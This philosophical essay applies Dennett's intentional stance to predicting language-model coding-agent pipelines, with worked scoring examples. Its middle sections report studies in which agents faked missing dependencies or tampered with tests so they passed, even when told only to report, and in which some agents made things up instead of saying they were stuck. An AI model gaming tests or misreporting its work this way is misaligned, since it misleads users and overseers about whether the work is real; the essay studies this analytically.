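# Predicting language-model agent pipelines by their goals: when Dennett's intentional stance pays

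## Three ways to predict a machine, and what an agent pipeline is

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor ascribes beliefs and goals to the system and expects it to do whatever serves those goals, given those beliefs. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the idea in 1971, with a chess-playing computer as the main example, and held that successful prediction is enough to justify ascribing beliefs and goals. Software developers now run programs that repeatedly call a language model, give it tools and feed the results back to it. People often predict what will happen by asking what the programs are trying to achieve, even when they could read the code and instructions. This is sometimes a quick way to the right answer, but sometimes reading the code would have been easier and more accurate.

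### The chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing against a computer and trying to predict its moves. One way is to establish the physical state of every component and trace the effects of the incoming energy through to the printed move. This is the physical stance. It would work in principle, but a computer has too many physical variables for anyone to do this. In practice, people use the physical stance when a machine breaks down. For example, it takes very little physics to predict that an unplugged machine will not reply.

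The design stance ignores the physics and relies on what the parts are for. Someone who knows the program can predict the computer's reply by following its instructions, provided that every part works as its designer intended. Often a much rougher idea of the design is enough. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The design stance can't predict behaviour that isn't part of the design, so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do means going back to physics.

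By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope of predicting a program's move was to work out the most rational one, given the rules and the aim of checkmate. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good enough to find the best move. The prediction can therefore fail in more ways. The program may have a weakness that makes it blunder, which nobody could foresee from this stance. The opponent may be mistaken about what information the machine has. Several moves may be equally good. Or the opponent may be the weaker player and miss the move that the machine finds.

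Dennett later described the method in steps. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Finally, the predictor predicts that the system will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

The "ought" means that the predictor credits the system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has put within reach, rather than looking inside it for beliefs. To attribute a false belief, the predictor must explain how the system came by it. The predictor also starts by assuming ideal rationality and lowers that estimate as the system's mistakes come to light. Dennett observes that people are slow to do this. When someone acts unexpectedly, they first suppose that the person had not heard something or cared more about something else, and only later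 that the person is irrational. This makes the intentional stance resilient, but with enough adjustments to beliefs and goals after the fact, one can explain almost anything. A goal-based prediction is therefore useful only if it is made before the behaviour.

The choice of stance is practical and doesn't commit anyone to the view that the chess computer really has beliefs. The intentional stance works best for someone playing against the computer, the design stance for someone redesigning it, and the physical stance for someone repairing it. One person can switch between them. Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to think the system is well designed for its goal and when predictions from physics or design are impractical. A thermostat meets only the first condition. Saying that it turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough predicts its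 behavior correctly, but anyone who knows what a thermostat does could already make that prediction.

### What is in a pipeline

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot run a command or retain anything from one request to the next. A pipeline adds both abilities with ordinary software. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a deliberately small example, a coding agent named Ark. It has 1,471 lines of Python, including 18 for the central loop.

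Ark's model is OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. The system prompt is a 33-line set of standing instructions sent with every request. It specifies the format of the model's replies, lists the tools, and forbids the model to change files it has not read. The five tools list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish the job. A memory records which tools have run and what they returned. The controlling program connects these parts, and a stopping rule ends the run when the model calls the finish tool or the program reaches its iteration limit.

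The harness is everything in a pipeline except the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), though usage varies. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) calls all of it the scaffold, while *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reserves "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for additions such as tools and memory.

One of the tasks that Valente set Ark was to fix an off-by-one error in the paging of an online shop's catalogue. A single pass round the loop goes like this:

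1. The program assembles the request: the system prompt, the task, any instructions specific to the project, a short summary of progress, and a record of the last four steps.
2. The model replies with a brief line of reasoning, the name of one tool and an input for it, for instance a request to read the file that handles the catalogue.
3. The program checks the form of the reply. If the reply is malformed, the program asks for a correction once, and ends the run if the correction is malformed too.
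4. The program runs the tool on a temporary copy of the project. If the model has asked for the tests, the program always runs the same command, which the model has no way to alter.
5. The result goes into memory and the next pass begins. If the model has asked to finish, the program instead checks the proposed change and asks the user to approve it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in much the same way, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. But Codex adds each result to the end of the whole earlier prompt and condenses the record only when it grows too long. This difference affects which beliefs a predictor can ascribe to each agent. By Dennett's rule, an agent that has read a file should know what is in it. If Ark read the file five steps ago, the contents are no longer in the request, and the summary records only that Ark read it. So even a predictor who takes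 the intentional stance has to check the harness to find out what the system could believe.

### Who chooses the next step

In Ark, the model picks each tool. Other pipelines give it less choice. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, calls a system a workflow if its code sets the path in advance, and an agent if the model directs its own process. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended problems whose steps nobody can list beforehand. Forecasting is therefore difficult, because developers use agents where they could not have written down what the system would do.

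Many systems fall in between. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents to find out what determines the next step in each. In nine of them, the model does. In two, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the code fixes the order of the stages. Aider leaves the choice of files to the user, but after each edit it automatically runs the tests and sends any errors back to the model, up to a set number of times. In Prometheus, the model picks tools within a stage, and the code controls the moves between stages, for instance by checking whether the pipeline has reproduced the bug.

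### A pipeline that fixes bugs

Suppose a company runs a pipeline that borrows from Aider and Prometheus. When a bug report comes in, the controlling program makes a planner call, which gives the model the report and a list of files and returns a plan. The program then makes a coder call, which gives the model the plan, a different system prompt, and tools for editing files and running commands. The model uses these tools in a loop until it replies with a message instead of a tool request. The program then runs the project's tests. If they pass, it submits the change and stops. If they fail, it makes another coder call with the test output, up to five times. If the tests still fail, it sends a report to a human. Reid and colleagues would count this pipeline as an agent, because it plans, acts and observes in a loop. In Anthropic's terms, it is a workflow that contains an agent.

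After a failed test run, the pipeline calls the coder again with the test output in the prompt, or reports to a human if no retries remain. It stops after the first successful test run or the sixth failed one. We can predict both behaviors from the code, whichever model is plugged in, as long as nothing crashes and the coder's tools cannot reach the program's own files. Attributing a goal to the pipeline doesn't improve these predictions and may make them worse. The pipeline will stop after six failed attempts even if only one test out of 200 still fails, whereas an agent determined to fix the bug would probably keep trying.

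The program has no branch for the case where the tests need a package that is not on the machine and the package server is out of reach. The missing package makes the tests fail, so the program calls the coder again, as it would after any other failure. To predict what happens next from the design, one would have to know how this particular model behaves when packages are missing, and nobody can work that out from its weights. The goal seems to make a prediction possible. A system that is trying to fix a bug should try to install the package, look for it elsewhere and, if all that fails, tell somebody.

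*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested a case much like this one. Agents had to set up software whose tests required a package they had no legitimate way to obtain, so the tests could pass only if an agent faked the package or tampered with the tests. In early runs, the agents tried a normal installation first, and when it failed, they almost always wrote a fake. In a later, more controlled experiment without countermeasures, two models (Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna) each got the tests to pass in all 16 runs.

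A predictor who had ascribed the goal "make the tests pass" would have been right every time, while one who had chosen "get the software working" would always have been wrong. These are rival goals because they fit the same behaviour while the package is available but lead to different predictions when it is missing. Ordinary work often doesn't show which goal a system has. On one of Valente's tasks, Ark wrote a fix that passed every test Ark had access to but raised the wrong kind of error for a customer record without an ID. A system that aimed only to pass the tests would do that, but so would one that aimed at a proper fix and overlooked a case.

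The wording of a task is a poor guide to an agent's goal. When Matter's agents were asked to configure the software and only report whether its tests passed, they faked the package in 24 of 24 runs, exactly as often as when the instructions asked them to make the tests pass.

The harness made a large difference. Matter gave Qwen a direct rule against home-made replacements and a tool for reporting the problem, and ended the run as soon as the model filed a report. The tests then passed in none of 16 runs. In Repo2Run, an existing setup agent, the same countermeasures at first had no effect. The passes fell to zero only after Matter also changed how the model called its tools and replaced a prompt that put more emphasis on passing tests. With 16 runs per condition, spread over two missing packages, the exact rates mean little, but a change from passing in every run to passing in none is hard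 to attribute to chance.

The model matters as well. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, withheld every fact that a set of edits depended on and counted how often each agent reported that it was stuck. In the same harness, Claude Code, Claude Opus did so in eight runs out of eight, Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5, running in Codex, did so in none of its eight runs. All the agents had the same job, so we cannot predict from the job alone whether an agent will report that it is stuck or make something up.

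"It is trying to fix the bug" therefore lacks the detail needed to predict what happens when a package is missing, and the same difficulty can arise in any pipeline. When does ascribing a goal improve on a forecast from the code, the prompts and the model's known habits by enough to justify the effort? Whose goal is it? If the coder replies that it cannot get the package, the program still runs the tests, records a failure and calls the coder again. It does this five times before any human hears of the problem, so the pressure to pass the tests comes partly from the loop. And when a goal-based prediction is wrong, was the mistake in the goal, in the information the predictor thought the system had, or in the assumption that the system acts rationally on them?

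## The philosophical case for judging goals by prediction

Dennett's claim about goals grew stronger over the years. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that an opponent may speak of a chess computer's beliefs and desires, because doing so gives good predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably, over a wide range of cases, is a believer in the fullest sense, with nothing further to find out. An obvious objection is that usefulness depends on the user, and a goal that exists only for people who find it useful doesn't seem to be a fact about the machine. Dennett's fullest answer, from 1991, depends on what makes a pattern real.

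### A goal as a shorter description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, begins with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. This makes five black bars, but random noise changes some of the dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. By Dennett's definition, data contain a pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

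Standard information theory gives the size of the saving. If noise has reversed a fraction p of the dots, the shortest list of exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). With 1% of the dots reversed, that is about 73 bits, plus a short description of the bars. With 25% reversed, it is about 730 bits, which is still a saving. With half reversed, it is the full 900, and the bars can no longer be detected. So a pattern can be real even if many of the details don't fit it.

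Which pattern to use is a practical matter. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones relies on a simple pattern that often fails, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown wins a larger share of his bets, but Jones works out each one faster and can place more of them. Both get rich. The better choice depends on how serious an error is and how much calculation the bettor can do. We should judge how useful a goal is for prediction by the same two criteria.

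The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how a goal can be a pattern of this kind. It is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with three turns on or stays on, and all other cells are off. This rule alone determines every later state of the grid, so anyone who applies it can predict the future perfectly. The cells can also be arranged into a working computer, which could play chess. Someone who knows this can predict what the computer will do by working out White's best move, instead of tracking a few trillion cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction may fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may drift in and break the machine, but it takes vastly less work.

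The description "It is trying to make the tests pass" compresses a pipeline's transcript in a similar way. It leaves out which commands the model ran and their order, but it correctly gives the outcome of most of Matter's early runs.

### What the Martian misses

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining Martians who know enough physics to predict everything people do, particle by particle, without treating anyone as having beliefs or goals, much as an engineer can predict a thermostat. If beliefs and goals are aids for predictors who can't do the physics, then from the Martians' point of view we seem to have none.

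Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. What they don't see is that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. The goal picks out what these movements have in common. It also allows predictions from very little information. A woman answers the telephone, and her side of the conversation reveals that her husband will be home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating every junction and every near-collision on the way. (Dennett admits a flaw in the story, since a Martian who enters a prediction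 contest with a human is already treating one human as an agent.)

A forecaster with unlimited computing power could, like Dennett's Martian, predict a pipeline by calculating each word the model will produce. This would give the exact command the coder tries first, but it would take many more calculations to show that the coder would have tried something else if that command had been unavailable. An operator needs this second fact to know whether blocking one command is enough.

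Goal-based predictions are also coarse. Dennett concedes that nobody can use the intentional stance to predict a trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words, though we may be able to use it to predict that the trader won't buy utilities today. We should likewise expect it to predict a pipeline's outcomes better than its individual commands.

### The lectern and the light switch

Dennett used the lectern in the room where he was speaking to show how empty a goal can be when someone picks it after seeing the behaviour. If the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there, it would be rational for it to stay where it is, which is what it does.

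Dennett answers that the goal gives us no predictive power that we lacked. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. This test is stricter than his 1991 definition, under which "the lectern wants to stay where it is" would count as an efficient description because it is much shorter than a minute-by-minute record of the lectern's position. But "the lectern stays where it is" predicts the same behavior without ascribing a desire. A goal is therefore worth ascribing only if it improves on the best description that leaves it out, and formal measures of goal-directedness include some version of this comparison. For a pipeline, that description combines the code, the prompts and the model's known habits.

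In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. We can legitimately ascribe three beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal, though doing so is hardly useful.

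McCarthy gives further rules for choosing between ascriptions. The machine's beliefs should include the obvious consequences of its other beliefs, change sensibly as observations come in, and be as consistent as possible. They should also make its behaviour look reasonably rational, given its goals. Among ascriptions that account for the behaviour equally well, McCarthy prefers the one with the fewest beliefs, so that none are ascribed to stones, and this rule also excludes beliefs for the lectern.

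McCarthy also explains why someone with a program's complete code might still ascribe beliefs to it. The program's current state may be hard to observe, and simulating it together with its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. No finite number of simulations will establish a general claim about its behavior, either. McCarthy, too, uses the Game of Life, imagining robots built from its cells that know the rule and the starting position. They can simulate their world only more slowly than it unfolds. No shortcut could work in every case, because a robot that had one could predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy concludes, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

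The developer of a pipeline is in much the same position. Even with all the code and the model's weights, the developer generally has to run the model to find out what it will write. A trial run shows what happened with one bug report on one occasion. The prediction "It will try to make the tests pass", if true, also covers reports that nobody has filed yet.

Ascribing a belief can be useful without ascribing a goal. McCarthy suggests that if a shared computer won't run someone's program, it may believe that the user's quota has run out or that the program has just run. A technician can check such possibilities while knowing little about the system's internals. In his notes *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy objects that Dennett demands an unnecessarily complete set of beliefs and goals, and compares this to starting the number system at 2 to convince people who doubt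 that numbers make sense. Similarly, a forecaster can use the fact that Ark has lost a file's contents without knowing Ark's goal.

Describing a system by its goals can be accurate but add nothing. A standard example comes from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993). We can describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and flicking the switch as our way of telling it what we want. Shoham observes that this description is coherent but useless, since we already have a simpler mechanical one. To justify a mental term, we would need a precise theory of what it means, a demonstration that the machine obeys the theory, and a nontrivial role for the theory in analysing or designing the machine.

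Shoham gives an example in which it is useful to describe machines as knowing things. Engineers who design networks of processors reason that processor B won't send its next message, because it knows that processor A doesn't yet know the network is working again. Researchers made this use of "know" precise by defining a processor as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every state of the whole network that is compatible with the processor's own state. They could have proved the same results by listing states, but the statements would have been very long.

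In the bug-fixing pipeline, the branch that calls the coder again after a failed test is like Shoham's light switch, because its mechanism is so simple that describing its goals adds nothing. The missing package case is different, but even there "it is trying to fix the bug" falls short of Shoham's standard, because nobody has said precisely what counts as trying or as a fix.

### The machine that looks up its answers

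Even if a goal predicts a machine's behaviour better than every simpler account, that may not show that the machine thinks. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that sensible behaviour is not enough. He imagined a machine in which programmers had stored every sensible conversation that two people could have by typing for an hour. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but all the intelligence is the programmers'. If Block is right, a system can be thoroughly predictable from the intentional stance and have no beliefs.

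One reply is that no such machine could exist. Dennett notes that when engineers add even 10% more inputs or recognised words to a system, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, so anything as versatile and compact as a brain must work on some economical principle. The same argument applies to pipelines. If each action could return any of ten results, a table covering runs of 50 steps would need 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A model therefore isn't looking up the whole of a long run in a table, but the economical principle behind its behaviour need not be a goal.

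Block's imagined machine converses sensibly for an hour by looking up each reply in a table. The machine only has to be possible in principle, and the example seems to succeed as an objection to Dennett's account of what belief is. It is a much weaker objection to using the intentional stance for forecasting. During the hour, anyone who doesn't have the table will predict the machine best by asking what a sensible person would say next. After the hour, the forecaster will still expect sensible conversation, but the table will have run out, and nothing in the conversation will have given any warning.

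### From familiar cases to new ones

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar point without any imaginary machines. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* urges AI safety researchers to stop asking whether a system is an agent and to ask how well the intentional stance predicts it. Shah replied that arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe are about what a system will do in circumstances unlike any in which people have observed it. If "it is an agent" means only that the stance has predicted the system well so far, a forecast for new circumstances needs support from something else, such as the system's mechanism, the trend across earlier systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

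A defender of the stance can answer that a good ascription should also hold in new situations, and that facts about training or mechanism only explain why it does. This concedes most of what Shah wants, since both sides now agree that past success is not enough by itself. Dennett agrees too, since he thinks we could predict the creatures of an unknown planet because natural selection gives us reason to expect behaviour that suits their needs. He adds that successful intentional predictions do not confirm any particular account of how a system works inside. For pipelines, the closest thing to natural selection is the model's training, together with whatever testing the developers did. Training and testing give us reason to expect goal-directed behaviour in situations like the ones they covered, and weaker reason elsewhere.

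Dennett also accepts that two ascriptions of beliefs and desires can be equally good overall and still disagree about something important. Brown and Jones both predict a woman called Ella well, and each treats his occasional errors as noise, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, that wouldn't necessarily show that Brown's account was better in general, and there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs and desires she really had.

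Whether or not that conclusion is right, the forecaster still has a problem, because a good record on ordinary days doesn't settle whom to believe about the exceptional one. A pipeline is easier to test than Ella because an experimenter can set up the exceptional case in advance and run it many times, as Matter did by withholding a package.

### Intentional language about language models

Writers on language models disagree about how much the intentional stance establishes. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* follows Dennett closely. It holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but that how well an observer predicts the system by treating it as one is objective.

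Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They accept "as-if" descriptions and use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy. But they insist that describing a system in intentional terms is not evidence that it has intentions, and that such a claim would need separate theoretical and empirical support. This is mainly because people readily ascribe intentions. Viewers of a 1940s animation saw pursuit and fear in the movements of triangles and circles, and users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy on the basis of superficial cues. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of agency soon fades with ELIZA but persists with today's models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might just strengthen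 the illusion.

They also describe the stance as purely practical, with no implications for what a system really is. That was Dennett's view in 1971, but by 1981 he held that having a belief is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Both views lead to the same forecasts, so someone who only wants to know what a pipeline will do needn't choose between them. The warning about triangles and chatbots does matter to that person, because a strong impression that the coder "really wants" to fix the bug is useful only once someone has turned it into a prediction and checked it.

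### When the prompt states the goal

Pipelines raise a difficulty that chess computers didn't. Suppose the coder's system prompt reads "Fix the bug in the report and make sure all tests pass." The prompt is part of the harness, so a forecast based on it looks like a design-based prediction. But Dennett argued in 1971 that anyone who calls something inside a system a message or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence". A command has no effect unless something understands it, and the theory still has to explain how that something works. We already have this explanation for a line of Python, because we know how a computer executes it. A forecaster who says the coder will make the tests pass because the prompt tells it to is assuming that something in the coder understands the instruction and follows it, and so is taking the intentional stance, with the goal taken from the prompt.

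It helps to imagine three forecasters.

- **The code reader** ignores what the prompts say and treats the model as a box that returns text or tool requests. This forecaster can predict the retries and the stopping point, but not what the coder will do when a package is missing.
- **The statistician** treats the prompt as a string of characters with known effects. Past runs show how often this model fakes a package when this string is present, and what the string means doesn't matter. This is a genuine use of the design stance, much like Dennett's example of a gardener who knows that heavy pruning produces denser foliage.
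- **The goal reader** takes the sentence at its word and works out what a rational agent with that aim would do. This forecaster can deal with a prompt that nobody has used before.

The statistician can turn into a goal reader without noticing. To predict the response to a new prompt, the statistician must decide which old prompts resemble it, and choosing those that mean the same thing relies on meaning again. Dennett accused the psychologist B. F. Skinner of a similar mistake. Skinner claimed to predict a trained animal's movements from stimuli alone, but his experimental box left the animal only one sensible movement to make. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, a law about movements predicts that the mouse will poke its nose into empty air, while anyone who thinks the mouse wants food expects it to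 take a fifth step.

The equivalent of moving the bar for a prompt is to change its words and keep its meaning, or the reverse. Dennett's example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typeface does. If a prompt works like the sign, paraphrases should have much the same effect, and one statement about the goal will replace a long table of wordings. If paraphrases have very different effects, the table will predict better.

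Matter's results show how someone who takes an agent's goal from its prompt can mispredict its behaviour. The agents faked the package even when their instructions asked only for a report on the tests. A statistician who had seen the runs under the other wording would have predicted this, and so would a forecaster who ignored the stated goal and inferred the goal "make the tests pass" from earlier behaviour. That forecaster is also using the intentional stance, so the mistake was copying the goal from the prompt.

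The stated goal may not even be what the developer wants. Dennett remarks that putting a desire into words often forces people to be more specific than they meant to be, like a diner who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "How many?" A developer who wants working software writes "make sure all tests pass" because tests are something that one can specify. (Whether a goal borrowed from a developer can belong to the pipeline is a separate question.)

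How much a goal appears to improve prediction therefore depends on the comparison. Almost any sensible reading of the prompt will look impressive against the code reader, who has thrown away most of the information about the task. The statistician is much harder to beat, because he has the same prompt and a record of what the pipeline has done before.

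## Measuring how much a goal helps prediction

Several groups of researchers have turned Dennett's test into a calculation. They make two forecasts of what a system will do, one that ascribes a goal to it and one that doesn't, and score both against its behaviour. The calculations differ mostly in the forecast without a goal, which can be based on a simple mechanism, on chance or, for a pipeline, on everything that can be learned from the code and prompts.

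### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) begins with three cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if it is colder than the setting" is about as short as "keep the room near the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" describes the network in six words, while a description of its mechanism would be mostly a long list of weights.

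Their test applies to any system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output, given everything that has happened so far. An agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each situation is, and it usually takes the action that is best by that function, with some chance of doing something else. An observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, so Orseau and colleagues average over all the candidates of each kind. This gives the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and its probability if the system is an agent. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives:

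P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The averaging penalises flexibility. A family of rules that could have produced almost any behaviour has to give each particular behaviour a low probability.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a rule that sets its next move based on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such rules, not counting those that involve chance. Described as an agent, the triangle is heading for one of the four balloons. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description gave to each of six paths. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

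| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

An agent is over 900 times as likely as a device to take the straight path to the magenta balloon. Even the triangle that wastes 30 steps on its way to the blue balloon counts as an agent, because a simple rule would be unlikely to lead it to a balloon that is so hard to reach.

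Some of the other results depend on which descriptions the researchers allowed. The triangle that switches goals counts as an agent only because they included agents whose goals can change. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.1, worse than the device description. The wall-follower had little chance of counting as an agent because all the candidate goals were balloons. The test only compares the two descriptions, so it gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, even though guessing evenly among the four directions would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

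The device in this test resembles the statistician among the three forecasters, who knows what usually follows what. Orseau and colleagues explicitly leave out the design stance, so their observer never sees source code. An observer of a pipeline often can see it, so a fair version of the test would give the device side the program and the prompts from the start, instead of making it work out from transcripts that a failed test leads to another call.

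### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal with chance. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it goes left or right. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fix a utility function. Here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
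2. For each average utility that the mouse could attain, find the least committed policy that attains it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the least committed one is as random as it can be without changing the average. (This is the "maximum entropy" in the name.) It assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does.
3. Pick the one of these policies that best predicts what the mouse really does, and subtract the score of a forecaster who gives every option the same probability.

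When there is only one decision to make, the policies in the second step all have the same form:

P(action) = exp(β × utility of action) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all the actions

The number β represents the mouse's competence. When β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and as β rises, it chooses the better option more reliably. MEG is the highest average of log P(action) − log(1/n) over all β, where n is the number of options.

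Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, which requires exp(β)/exp(−β) = 4, so β is about 0.69. Its average score in bits is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72. A forecaster who gives each direction a 50% chance scores −1, so using the goal improves the score by 0.28 bits. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the policy scores 0, an improvement of 1 bit. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give improvements of 0.19 and 0.69.) The figures are the same for a coder that picks the more useful of two options 80% of the time, or always. Describing the bars in Dennett's dot pictures also saves 0.28 bits per dot if noise has reversed a fifth of the dots.

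Scores for separate decisions add up, so a longer task can provide more evidence. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores a full bit, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this counterintuitive can add a minus sign to the score when β is negative.

When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a corner while gusts of wind pushed it towards a cliff. The more often they made the agent act at random, the lower its scores fell, nearly to zero. They also calculated the best policy for goal areas of one to four squares. Widening the area from one square to four halved the score for the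 true goal, from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its path better than the true goal did. If something blocked those squares, an agent optimised for the wider goal would head for the others, and a prediction based on the better-scoring goal would be wrong.

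MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. The program in the bug-fixing pipeline submits a change whenever the tests pass. The measure could therefore never favour submission over passing the tests as the coder's goal, even if the coder wanted its changes submitted.

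MEG is hard to apply to a real pipeline. Transcripts alone aren't enough, because the measurement requires running other policies in the same environment, and complicated tasks may need too much computation. The choice of outcome also matters. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly directed at performing those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. It would be better to measure goal-directedness towards test results or the state of the files.

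Even with a sensible outcome, a system can score high without needing to be treated as an agent. Shoham's light switch, for example, scores the full bit because it always turns on or off as the user flicks it.

### Scoring forecasts for the bug-fixing pipeline

Logarithms can also score individual forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened scores log₂ p bits, which is 0 if p is 1 and negative otherwise. A forecaster expects the highest score from stating the probabilities they believe. The difference between two forecasters' scores measures how much better one did. The probabilities in the following examples are invented.

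Suppose the bug-fixing pipeline meets a missing package, and the coder can do one of four things: keep looking for the package, write a substitute, edit the tests or report that it is stuck. A forecaster with no information gives each option a probability of 0.25. Another, who thinks the coder wants the tests to pass, gives 0.7 to the substitute and 0.1 to each of the others. If the coder writes a substitute, ascribing the goal raises the forecaster's log score by log₂(0.7/0.25) = 1.49 bits. If the coder does anything else, ascribing the goal lowers the score by 1.32 bits. If the coder writes a substitute in 70% of runs, the average gain is 0.64 bits.

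Suppose the tests have failed and there are retries left. Someone who has read the code gives a probability of 1 to the program calling the coder again. Someone who reasons that a system trying to fix a bug will probably keep trying gives it 0.8, and does worse by log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits. After the sixth failure, the program reports to a human. The code reader again gives this a probability of 1, while the other forecaster gives it 0.2 and does worse by another 2.32 bits. Over all six failures, the forecaster who relies on the goal does worse by 3.93 bits.

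Yet the 0.8 forecast would have looked good beside a coin toss. Against someone who gives equal chances to another call and a report, it gains 0.68 bits each time the program calls the coder again. Beating chance is therefore not the same as beating the design stance. The payoff of a goal is the average of

log₂ P(what happened | goal) − log₂ P(what happened | code, prompts and the model's known habits)

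This can be negative, whereas MEG never falls below zero.

In the missing-package case, the code reader can predict little, but the statistician may do well. If the same model wrote a substitute in 90% of similar runs, the statistician's forecast beats the goal-based one by 0.36 bits whenever the model does so again. If there are no similar runs on record, the statistician falls back to a probability of 0.25, and the goal-based forecast wins by 1.49 bits when the model writes a substitute.

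Under this scoring rule, a forecaster who gives a crash no chance gets an infinitely bad score if the program crashes. A careful code reader would instead give the next call a probability of 0.999, for a penalty of only about a thousandth of a bit each time the program works as written.

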